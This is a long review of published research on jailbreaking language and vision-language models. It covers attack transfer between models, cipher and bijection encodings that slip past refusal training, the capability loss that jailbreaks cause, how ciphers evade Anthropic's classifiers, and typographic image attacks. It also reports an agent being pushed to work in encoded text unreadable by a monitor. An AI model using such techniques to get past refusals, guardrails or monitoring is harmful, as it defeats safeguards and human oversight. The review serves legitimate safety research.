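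For the third test, Gupta and colleagues returned to the VLMs of the 2024 study. They optimised text suffixes against two VLMs at a time and tried them on 14 others without any image. Success on the new models ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the language model was the same. Text attacks can therefore transfer between models that resisted transferred images, though they often fail.

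### How well the explanation holds up

An image is also an input, which is a problem for this explanation. In the mathematical version, changing pixels changes the input, so the attack should transfer perfectly, as it did between the image classifiers. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a VLM, because the language model produces the answer and receives the image only as a set of internal numbers. That is reasonable for models with a connector, but it is a further assumption and not part of the proof.

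Their best evidence for the assumption is that attacks transferred when they optimised the connector's output instead of the pixels that enter the vision encoder. They also found that no two of the VLMs they compared represented images similarly just after the connector. Together, these results suggest that transfer fails at the connector. This would also explain why the near-copy in the 2024 study was immune, since its additional training stage changed the connector.

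The question is still open. An earlier study led by Javier Rando in 2024 also failed to transfer images between Chameleon models, which have no separate connector and process images and text together from the start. Gupta and colleagues suggest that these models also represent images differently from one another, but they did not test this.

The other problem is that soft prompts can be adjusted much more freely than ordinary suffixes, as well as entering the model at a different point. A soft prompt in these tests had 80 vectors, each with many freely adjustable values, while a suffix is a few tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attack with that much freedom could fail to transfer because it overfits to one model. The classifier experiment is evidence against this being the whole explanation, because pixels are also freely adjustable and those attacks did transfer. But the classifiers were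 far more alike than any two commercial chatbots.

The location of a change therefore seems to matter, and a close match between representations seems to be enough for transfer. How close the match has to be is still unknown. Cosine similarity cleanly separated the related language models from the independent ones. A second measure, which compares the overall structure of two models' representations, separated them less clearly. The related models scored above 0.99, but independent pairs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99.

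### Text jailbreaks and similar models

If attack text transfers because models respond alike to the same input, it should transfer best between the most similar models. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025; also titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*), using 20 open language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and drew ten responses to each prompt from every model.

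They measured how similar two models were using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, and calculated how much the two lists overlapped. Rotating a representation doesn't change which prompts are near each other, so this measure ignores the kind of difference that makes a representation-space attack fail. It therefore suits text attacks, for which only the models' responses have to match.

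For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. It was a good predictor for every highly similar pair. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for attacks to transfer. The relationship between similarity and transfer was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, the models come from only three families, and models in one family usually share training data and safety methods as well as representations, so the cause is hard to isolate.

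Angell and colleagues deliberately made models more similar in three pairs from different families. They used distillation, training one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the imitator's own refusals so that it would still refuse harmful requests. In one pair, the similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, as did GCG suffixes made specifically for the imitator.

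This is stronger evidence than the correlation, and it supports what Zou and colleagues had suspected about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It also matters for closed models, because an attacker can collect harmless answers from a commercial chatbot without sending it a suspicious request. However, the experiment used only open models, and the largest one imitated had 27 billion parameters.

Angell and colleagues also found that weaker judges greatly overestimated transfer because they often counted harmless answers as successes. They used a judge that also scores how useful an answer is for the harmful purpose.

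### The 2026 claims of transferable images

Two papers from 2026 claim to have made universal images that transfer between models. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute earlier failures to images that fit one model too closely and to a search that required exact wording in the model's answer. They looked for patterns that still work when the image is moved, rotated or resized, and they rewarded answers with the right meaning. Using only one model to optimise their images, they report higher success on unseen models than earlier optimised images achieved. They tested six open models and three small commercial ones.

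This approach tends to produce recognisable structures such as letters and shapes. Different vision encoders probably all detect these, so such an image may act as a shared input in Gupta and colleagues' sense. If so, the result fits their explanation better than it first appears to.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Jailbreak Connectivity* that images that jailbreak a model are not isolated points. On Qwen3-VL-8B, they found a curved path between two such images along which all 21 sampled images also worked, while only 12 of 21 worked along the straight line. They then searched along such paths for images that would also work on other models.

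The universal image succeeded on 34 of 40 unseen requests on Qwen3-VL-8B, where an earlier method succeeded on 17. The same image succeeded on 22 of 40 on a second model, InternVL3.5-8B. This is the only transfer result for a universal image in the paper's main experiments, and with only 40 requests, the true success rate on InternVL3.5-8B could be between about 40% and 69%.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
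|---|---|---|
| Models in the universal test | More than 40, with 30 attacked singly | One attacked, one other target |
| Information about the target | None | The method uses classifiers trained on the target's past responses |
| Judge | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-6 |
| Comparison on the new model | The same image before optimisation | None given beside the result |
| Result | Little or no transfer except between near-copies | 22 of 40 requests |

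The percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different judges. Plain text requests succeeded only 5% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B in the paper's main benchmark, so the image very probably had an effect, despite the missing comparison. But the two models build on the same family of language models, Qwen3. Although sharing a language model did not help in the 2024 tests, it makes this pair a weak test of transfer between unrelated systems.

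The paper reports its higher success rates for images that were each made for a single harmful request, a setting Schaeffer and colleagues did not study. Images made on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 79% on Google's Gemma 3 12B. On commercial models, they succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep, a typographic attack.

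These attacks also relied on information about the target. Zhang and colleagues trained two small classifiers for each target model, one to predict whether it would answer and one to predict whether the answer would be harmful. On InternVL3.5-8B, the success rate fell from 70% to 39% without the answer classifier and to 55% without the harm classifier. The images worked slightly more often on Gemma 3 than on the model they were made on, which is unusual for pure transfer. An attacker who can query a commercial model could gather the same information, but would have to send it many suspicious images, and the developer might notice.

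Only part of the success depends on such classifiers. FORCE, a rival method that tries to make images less specific to the model they were optimised on, reached 66% on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma 3 in the same tests, only about four points less. So images made for a single request now seem to transfer fairly well between some recent open models.

*Jailbreak Connectivity* narrows the 2024 result but does not overturn it. It shows that a universal image can transfer between at least one pair of models that are not near-copies, so the 2024 failures were not a fixed property of VLMs. One pair cannot show that such transfer is common, and the 2024 study claimed only that it was extremely difficult. For the developer of a closed model, images made for single requests are the more immediate concern, because an attacker with one harmful goal does not need a universal image.

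## Why does encoding a request change whether a model refuses it?

The suffixes and images described so far add something to a request but leave it readable, whereas an encoding rewrites the request itself. For example, shifting each letter of "boil the rice" forward one place in the alphabet gives "cpjm uif sjdf". Anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. But a model that reads "boil" as a single token will probably split "cpjm" into fragments that mean nothing on their own, and a filter that learned to react to "boil" won't find that word in the encoded text.

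An encoding helps an attacker only if the model can undo it, so a very hard encoding fails. A very easy one also fails, because the model reads the request almost as if it were plain text and refuses as usual. The decoding window is the range of difficulty between these extremes, where the model can decode the request but its safety training or guardrail cannot recognise it, which is a case of mismatched generalisation.

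Let u be the probability that the model understands an encoded request, and c the probability that it complies once it has understood. The attack succeeds with probability u × c. Suppose a model refuses to give recipes, and someone tries three encodings:

easy: 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.10

moderate: 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49

hard: 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.05 (to two decimals).

Now suppose the developer releases a more capable model with the same safety training, and this model correctly decodes the hard encoding 80% of the time. The hard encoding then succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, an increase due entirely to the model's better decoding.

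### CipherChat and the first evidence

The Base64 results of Wei and colleagues fit this explanation, since the attack succeeded far more often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) used a method called CipherChat to compare many encodings. The prompt told the model it was an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher, and gave three encoded examples of harmful questions with harmful answers. The request followed in the same cipher, and a program decoded the reply.

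The tests covered 199 requests in each of 11 areas, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The most effective encoding for English replaced each character with its ASCII code, the standard number computers use for it. It succeeded in 23.7% of cases on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on GPT-4.

Most of that gap seems to come from the models' ability to read the encoding. In the area of crime, human annotators found 48% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's ASCII replies coherent and relevant, compared with all of GPT-4's. The attack success rates were 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.3% for GPT-4. Dividing each success rate by the share of coherent, relevant replies suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied in about 78% of the cases it could handle and GPT-4 in about 68%. In the notation above, u doubled from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and c did not rise. The estimate is rough because the annotators read only 50 replies per cipher,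 and the judge may have marked some incoherent replies as unsafe.

The encoding was not the only cause of these successes. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the prompt one at a time, with these results for GPT-4 on crime:

| Prompt | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 0% |
| Plain text with harmful examples | 1.0% |
| ASCII without examples | 6.5% |
| ASCII with harmless examples | 2.0% |
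| ASCII with harmful examples | 68.3% |

With one cipher, neither the encoding nor the harmful examples did much alone. Other ciphers depended less on harmful examples, and with harmless ones, Morse code still succeeded 39.7% of the time and a simple alphabet shift 25.6%.

One CipherChat variant described the conversation as being in cipher but used only plain English. It succeeded on 70.9% of the crime requests, which a decoding window can't explain. The variant resembles role-play more than encryption, and the role-play effect may also account for some of CipherChat's success with real ciphers.

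Yuan and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude 2 could decode requests and still refuse them. It gave coherent replies to 96% of the ASCII requests about crime, and none was unsafe. Alphabets that the researchers invented failed on every model they tried, even with more than ten examples. They concluded that a cipher had to appear in the pretraining data to work, but this conclusion held for only about a year.

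### Familiar codes and unfamiliar ones

If safety training can cover ASCII, it can presumably cover other well-known encodings. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, tested this by recording how often a model decoded a request as well as how often it complied. They used 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The results for GPT-4o were:

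| Encoding | Requests decoded | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% |
| Best two less familiar schemes | 94% and 98% | 40% each |
| Best combination of two schemes | 92% | 78% |

GPT-4o decoded all the Base64 requests and complied with five of them. It decoded slightly fewer of the requests in other encodings, but complied with 20 or 39, depending on the encoding. Wei and colleagues had succeeded with Base64 on GPT-4 34% of the time, though with different requests. Handa and colleagues infer that developers had since trained their models on common encodings. They had no access to the training data, but the Base64 result is hard to explain otherwise.

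Combining encoding schemes made the attack less effective on weaker models because the requests became too hard for them to decode. On Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best single scheme succeeded 66% of the time and the best combination only 32%. The model decoded almost none of the combined requests, and the encoding that worked best on GPT-4o was too hard for it.

Encoding explains little of some high success rates. Handa and colleagues added a sentence to each request encouraging a detailed answer. When the requests were in plain text, this sentence got no harmful answers from GPT-4o, but it got them for 66% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. The best encoding raised the Llama figure to 88%.

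Models also don't need to decode every word to answer a request. On harmless test sentences, decoding success fell by about 23 percentage points when the researchers replaced the letters with random ones, so the models were partly guessing from what a sentence usually looks like. In one scheme, GPT-4o fully decoded only 6% of requests but answered 16% in ways the judge called harmful. It may have understood some requests from fragments, though the judge may have mislabeled a few of the answers.

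A low success rate is therefore ambiguous unless the researchers also test whether the model can decode the requests. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of defences that decode a request before checking it, one target model could not restate any request written in Base64, although a separate check confirmed that the encoding was reversible. Because that model could not read the requests, its resistance to Base64 is not evidence about its safety training, and a successor that reads Base64 might comply.

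### Matching the difficulty to the model

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) gave attackers a way to search for the decoding window. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here from letters to other letters or to strings of digits, so every encoded message has exactly one decoding. Their program generates a random mapping, teaches it to the model through worked examples in the prompt, and sends the request encoded with it. Because the mapping is new each time, the model can't have seen it in training. A year earlier, attacks using encodings the model hadn't seen in training had failed.

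The program controls the difficulty through the number of letters that the mapping changes, from none (plain text) to all 26, and the length of the string that replaces each letter. An attacker can raise the difficulty for a strong model, lower it for a weak one, and draw a new mapping whenever an attempt fails.

Huang and colleagues tested 320 harmful requests. GPT-4o mini judged the answers first, then people removed its false positives using strict criteria. The comparison column counts a request as a success if any of 11 earlier encodings worked on it.

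| Model | Attempts per request | Bijection learning | Any of 11 earlier encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20 | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 59.1% | 28.1% |

The 86.3% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet counts a request as a success if at least one of 20 attempts worked. Repeated attempts more than doubled the success rate on every model, so a single attempt on that model must have succeeded less than 43% of the time. The earlier encodings had only 11 attempts between them, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but the difference in attempts probably doesn't explain a gap of 65 points.

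Difficulty had the same effect as in the toy example. As the researchers changed more letters, refusals by Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini fell to zero, incoherent and unhelpful answers became more common, and attack success rose and then fell. Within most model families they tested, attacks on the more capable model reached a higher peak success rate. Gemini models were an exception to the rise and fall, because attack success on them kept rising as the encoding got easier.

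Huang and colleagues offer computational overload as another explanation for the window. The model has to decode the request, judge whether it is safe, compose an answer and encode that answer, all with limited computation. If decoding uses too much of it, the model judges safety less well. In support, they found that MMLU scores fell steadily as the encoding got harder, so the encoding was degrading other abilities too.

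The evidence does not settle which explanation is right. Both predict fewer refusals for harder codes, which take more computation and are also further from anything in the safety training. Overload could explain GPT-4o's Base64 result, since the model decoded Base64 more reliably than less familiar schemes. But it less easily explains why an earlier generation, which also decoded Base64 well, complied more often. Safety training on familiar encodings is a simpler explanation for that change.

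### Guardrails that read the same code

Huang and colleagues also tested Wei and colleagues' idea of safety-capability parity by placing guardrails on the inputs and outputs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each guardrail was a language model that received the whole conversation, including the examples that taught the code. With no guardrail and six attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 73.8% of the requests.

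| Guardrail model | Change in attack success | Harmless encoded requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9 points lower | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Near zero success | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 points lower | 0% |

As a filter, Claude 3 Haiku stopped the attack by blocking nearly every encoded message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was exactly as capable as the target and blocked nothing harmless, but it missed most of the attacks. Equal capability was not enough, at least for a general-purpose model prompted to act as a filter. Like the two boundaries described earlier, Sonnet and the target probably failed on the same inputs, because they had the same safety training. Using a filter also tripled the cost of each answer.

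### Arbitrary ciphers on newer models

In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) taught secret codes to models from 2025 and 2026 through the prompt alone, using swaps between pairs of letters. Earlier researchers had taught commercial models secret codes by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a user's own data. Each of Rivasseau's success rates comes from only five samples.

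| Model | Successes in five samples | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | Detailed answers |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 5 | Detailed answers, shorter by June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | Little detail, and answers often broke off |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 5 when combined with a known multi-step jailbreak |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 | 0 | Gibberish or vague text |

At 95% confidence, five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%, and one success out of five with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The results show that the attack can work on these models, but the samples are too small to rank the models.

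Rivasseau found that the models refused when the number of letter swaps was below a threshold and complied when it was above. He takes this as support for a hypothesis close to overload, in which a sufficiently difficult task makes the model drop its safety training but keep its helpfulness. A simpler possibility is that the models were reacting to the one dangerous word in the test request, and that the threshold is just the point at which the swaps made it unrecognisable. His standard list of swaps disguised that word at about the seventh swap, and Claude Sonnet 4 began to comply reliably at exactly seven. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, three swaps chosen to disguise the word were enough.

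Bijection learning had taught models arbitrary codes through prompts two years before Rivasseau presented his attack as the first of its kind without fine-tuning. In that earlier work, Huang and colleagues succeeded on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku with easier codes and more attempts, which casts doubt on Rivasseau's claim that older models are too weak to be vulnerable. The zeros in the table may reflect codes that were too hard for those models.

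The most useful finding for defenders is that the cipher no longer got past the models' refusal training when reasoning was on. Reasoning is the text that many newer models write for themselves before they answer, and here the models first used it to write the request out in plain English. Both explanations of the window predict this result, because the model has finished decoding and has the request in a familiar form when it judges it. Rivasseau switched reasoning off in all his experiments, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, does not let users do so. He expects it and later Claude models to resist the attack in its current form, though he points out that the encoded text could still get past a separate guardrail.

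### What a decoded answer is worth

An attacker who gets an answer through a cipher may get a worse one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, introduced a way to measure this. Checking whether a harmful answer is correct takes expertise and is risky in itself, so they made models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. If A₀ is the accuracy without any refusal training or jailbreak and A₁ is the accuracy through the jailbreak, the tax is

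(A₀ − A₁) / A₀.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 cooking questions correctly in plain text and 60 when the questions are encoded. It loses 20 percentage points, which is 25% of its plain-text accuracy (20/80). A weaker model that falls from 40 to 20 also loses 20 points, but that is half of its plain-text accuracy.

Nikolić and colleagues found taxes ranging from almost nothing to 92%, with no clear relation between an attack's tax and how often it worked. None of their eight attacks was a cipher. They also found that the tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama 3.1 models. If this held generally, it would be reassuring, because developers could expect jailbreaks to keep damaging the answers of future models.

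Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found otherwise in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on five Claude models, and also tested one of the models at its maximum reasoning effort. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside experts who had attacked Anthropic's systems. They put harmless biology and science questions through each jailbreak and compared the scores with those for the same questions in plain text. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking, such as telling the model to decode everything first, and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

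They measured the loss in nearly the same way as Nikolić and colleagues, but counted every question. A question that the model failed to decode therefore counts as a wrong answer, whereas the earlier study left out questions that got no answer. The average accuracies for the weakest and strongest configurations were:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: plain → jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: plain → jailbroken | Loss |
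|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 39.5% | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.5% |
| WMDP Bio (biological knowledge) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.0% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.3% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 31.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 30.2% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 31.1% | 97.0% → 73.2% | 24.5% |
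| Average loss | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The first entry is (64.6 − 39.1)/64.6 = 39.5%. By the same calculation, the models in between lost an average of about 24% (Sonnet 4), 19% (Sonnet 4.5), 12% (Opus 4.5) and 11% (Opus 4.6 without extra thinking). The loss is smaller for each more capable model.

Nearly two-thirds of the 7.7% drop comes from CloningScenarios. On the other four benchmarks, the strongest configuration's score fell 3.5% on average. Its plain-text score on CloningScenarios was 97%, far above any other model's, so that score had further to fall.

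All the questions are multiple-choice, so the scores probably understate the damage to weaker models. Guessing among the four options of a GPQA question scores about 25%. Haiku 4.5 scored 39.6 points above that level in plain text but only 14.1 points above it when jailbroken, so it lost 64% of its accuracy above guessing. Measuring from the guessing level raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking only from 5.5% to 7.6%. Requests for long, open-ended answers have no options to guess from, so a weak model working through a cipher may be even less useful to an attacker than the table suggests.

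### Why stronger models lose less

Whether a model can decode the text explains much of the difference. When Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models on GPQA, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Simple encodings such as Base64 and Morse code hardly reduced the stronger models' accuracy, but a few elaborate ones still reduced every model's accuracy considerably.

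Jailbreaks that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more. The rank correlation between tokens added and accuracy lost was 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks and 0.59 among the ciphers alone. After controlling for length, how improbable the text was under a model made no measurable difference. The loss seems to come more from the amount of text to decode than from how unusual the text is.

Performance fell more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on tasks that need recall. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. Haiku 4.5 did not show this pattern. Its performance fell by about a third on every benchmark, probably because it often failed to decode the question and never got as far as the reasoning. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

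These results are hard to reconcile with the Llama results of Nikolić and colleagues, but the two studies used different attacks. In the earlier study's most damaging attacks, another language model rewrote the prompt around the question. If that rewriting distracts the target model or changes what the question seems to ask, a larger model may do no better. A cipher preserves the question exactly, so a model that can decode it can recover the full question. Neither study tested this explanation directly, and they also differ in the model families they used and in how hard the researchers tried to get good answers.

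An early experiment with agents suggests that jailbreaks reduce performance more on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks, which required searches and delegation to other agents, to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. By default, the agent decoded the instructions once and continued in plain English, which a monitor could read, so the researchers pushed it to keep working in encoded text. Despite the pushing, it reverted to plain text in a quarter to three-quarters of its turns under each cipher. Its average score fell by 40% across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, compared with 8–15% on the single questions. An attacker who put more work into the method might lose less performance, and the researchers call the result preliminary.

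### Getting past a production guardrail

A cipher is dangerous on a protected system only if it gets past the guardrail and leaves the answer usable. Zhu and colleagues measured the first condition separately, using 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers. They applied each jailbreak, collected the response, and ran the exchange through the latest deployed classifier.

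Most of the jailbreaks almost never got through, regardless of how much they damaged the answers. This weakens Rivasseau's argument that encoded text passes by default because no classifier can train on all the possible codes. There are too many to train on, since the 26 letters alone allow about 4 × 10²⁶ orderings, but a classifier can flag scrambled text without having trained on the particular code, and Anthropic's evidently catches many ciphers somehow. Rivasseau's evidence on this point is also thin. His fullest success on an Anthropic model was on Claude Sonnet 4, which is not one of the three protected models. His published example from Claude Sonnet 4.5 concerned explosives, while the classifier in Zhu and colleagues' test screens for biological content.

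Complex ciphers were among the few exceptions. They evaded the classifier in 52–92% of cases (13 to 23 of 25 prompts) but reduced the model's capability by about a third. The evasion rates count every exchange that the classifier let through, which would include any in which the model refused or produced nonsense, so the share of useful harmful answers could be lower.

Zhu and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on this trade-off to leave every attacker who beats the guardrail with a much weaker model. One attack they tested, an automatically optimised prefix that leaves the question in plain text, evaded the classifier in 92–100% of cases and reduced the model's performance by less than 5%. For ciphers, the trade-off still held in 2026, but the loss comes mostly from decoding, and the decoding loss has shrunk with each more capable model they tested.

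Their figures come from one developer's models and from harmless questions that stand in for harmful ones. The researchers expect the trend to hold for other developers' models and assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to dangerous tasks, but they tested neither. They recommend that developers measure the loss for each combination of model, jailbreak and task before relying on it as protection.

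## What changes when the instruction is written inside an image?

Unlike a cipher, which disguises the words of a request, a typographic attack leaves them readable but puts them in an image, so the model receives them as visual input instead of text.

### From pixels to words

Suppose a model refuses to give recipes. A user uploads a picture of the words "boil the rice" and types only a request to follow the instruction in the picture. The vision encoder divides the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels, divided into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, becomes 16 × 16 = 256 vectors. The connector converts these vectors, and the language model receives them in one sequence with the typed tokens. Attention lets the model combine the two.

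The system never has to turn the picture into a string of characters. A guardrail that checks only the typed text therefore processes only a harmless request. To find "boil the rice", it would have to examine the picture, for example with optical character recognition (OCR) software, which extracts text from images.

A typographic attack contains an instruction that a person can read, which makes it easier to spot than the optimised images described earlier. The attacker doesn't need the model's gradients or weights, and the attack can work on any model that reads text in images.

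### The first typographic jailbreaks

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) put 500 forbidden questions to six open VLMs. They reworded each question as a text for the model to complete, put that text in an image, and sent the image with a neutral typed request. The attack's average success rate was 82.5%, compared with 44.8% when the original questions were typed. People checked the answers, and a question counted as a success if any of five attempts worked.

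The gain varied widely between models. Success rose from 23.8% to 82.6% on a model built on Llama 2, but only from 83.4% to 85.2% on one built on an early version of Vicuna, which had little safety training. On CogVLM it rose from 8.2% to 87.0%, but the starting figure was low mostly because the model had trouble with questions that came without an image.

Gong and colleagues also separated the effect of the image from the effect of the rewording, using 50 questions and three of the models.

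| Form of the request | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Plain question, in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Completion task, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Completion task, harmful part in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

Moving a plain question into an image lowered success on two of the three models. The image greatly increased success only when combined with the completion task.

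Gong and colleagues attribute the result to a gap in training. Developers train the vision components to match images with words of the same meaning, but they train the language model for safety on text alone. As evidence, they compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. On LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the representations formed two separate groups when the questions were typed but overlapped when the questions were images. On CogVLM, they overlapped in both cases.

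In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) moved only the key phrase of each request into an image. The rest of the question stayed as typed text, with a reference to the image in place of the phrase. Across 13 categories of request, the average attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 41.01% to 71.52%.

The average combines two very different groups of categories. Five concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, where an answer counts as unsafe if it expresses a political opinion or lacks a disclaimer. Typed requests in these categories already succeeded about 88% of the time. In the other eight, which include fraud and malware, success rose from about 11% to 55%. The readable words caused most of the overall increase, since a generated picture of the subject raised the average by only 4.36 points.

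A filter that reads text in images can still miss harmful instructions. When Gong and colleagues ran OCR on their images, it detected the text about 89% of the time. But Llama 2, used as a classifier, classified only 40% of the extracted texts as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool only 30%. The filter's main weakness was in classifying the text. OpenAI said it had protected GPT-4V, its first GPT-4 model to accept images, with an OCR check. The original method succeeded on 34% of questions to that model, and a version that spread the harmful words over several images succeeded on 70%.

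### The same prompts as text and as images

The image form did much worse in a larger comparison from April 2026. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models as typed text and as black text on a white image. They used twelve font sizes, from 6 to 28 pixels, on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Model | Typed text | Image, best font size | Image, 6 pixels |
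|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% | 1.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.9% | 48.2% | 23.9% |

Writing the instruction inside an image lowered attack success on all four models, even at the best font size. Balakrishnan and colleagues call the text and image forms comparable on Mistral and Qwen3-VL. That is fair for Qwen3-VL, but the 9.5-point drop on Mistral is too large to be chance with 1,000 prompts.

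Writing the prompt in an image raised the success rate only on Qwen3-VL, and only for two of the four types of prompt. At 20 pixels, the rate rose from 71.6% to 72.9% for prompts with a GCG suffix and from 33.9% to 38.7% for prompts from GPTFuzz, a program that mutates known jailbreaks. Each rise amounts to three more prompts. The study also reports two overall rates for Qwen3-VL on undistorted text at 20 pixels, 48.2% and 43.4%, so repeating a test can change the rate by as much as the larger rise.

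On the two models that best resisted prompts in images, GCG prompts lost the most effectiveness when moved from text to images. Their success rate fell from 76.4% to 4.9% on GPT-4o and from 59.4% to 11.4% on Claude. This is consistent with a GCG suffix depending on an exact sequence of tokens, which a picture of the suffix doesn't give the model. The study did not test that explanation, and GCG prompts worked about as well in images as in text on Qwen3-VL.

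The choice of prompts probably favoured text over images. All 1,000 were jailbreaks written or optimised as text, whereas Gong and colleagues started from plain questions and designed the wording to suit an image. GPT-4o judged the responses by a broad rule that counted any information useful to someone with harmful intent as a success, even with warnings attached.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also turned off the provider guardrails for GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral, and ran Qwen3-VL on their own server. Their results therefore measure the models' trained refusals. In a deployed product, a text filter might block many of the typed prompts but miss the same words in an image, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage of using an image in an attack.

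The text had to be large enough to read. Attack success rose steeply as font size increased from 6 to 10 pixels and changed little above 12. The effect of distorting readable text varied by model and type of distortion. A 30-degree rotation cut success from 74.5% to 37.7% on Mistral and from 18.0% to 8.3% on Claude, but left it at about 6% on GPT-4o. Heavy blur cut success to 26.7% on Mistral and 0.7% on Claude.

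### Whether refusals follow the words into the image

A model's training on typed text may still make it refuse harmful text once it has read the words in an image. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested this on ten open models by pairing a neutral typed request with either a harmful picture or an image of harmful text. Refusal rates ranged across models from 10% to 93% for the pictures and from 62% to 100% for the text, and all ten models refused the text more often.

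Li and colleagues then looked for neurons (single values inside the network) that cause refusal. For typed text, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of each model's neurons. Replacing those neurons' values with their averages on safe requests lowered refusals of similar typed requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and suppressing them had no consistent effect. They conclude that refusal depends mainly on a mechanism for text, which words in an image can also activate. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from two open models. With the same unsafe image, harmful typed wording produced a much stronger internal refusal signal than harmless wording.

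Models seem slightly less likely to refuse a harmful request when it is written in an image than when it is typed. Across the ten models Li and colleagues tested, the average refusal rate was 92.6% for typed harmful requests and 87.5% for harmful text in an image with a neutral typed request. Eight of the ten refused less often with the image. The comparison is rough because the typed wording changed as well.

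*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) found a gap of similar size, with attack success rising by an average of 6.99 percentage points when harmful requests were written as images. In *CSR-Bench* (2026), four of five open models were less safe when a request combined text and image than when equivalent content came as text alone.

Lee and colleagues found that the image form can matter even when nothing harmful is involved. They gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model already believed, as typed text or as a picture of the same text, and recorded how often the model adopted the passage's answer. If F_I is that rate for the image and F_T the rate for the text, their measure is

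G = 100 × (F_I − F_T) / (F_I + F_T).

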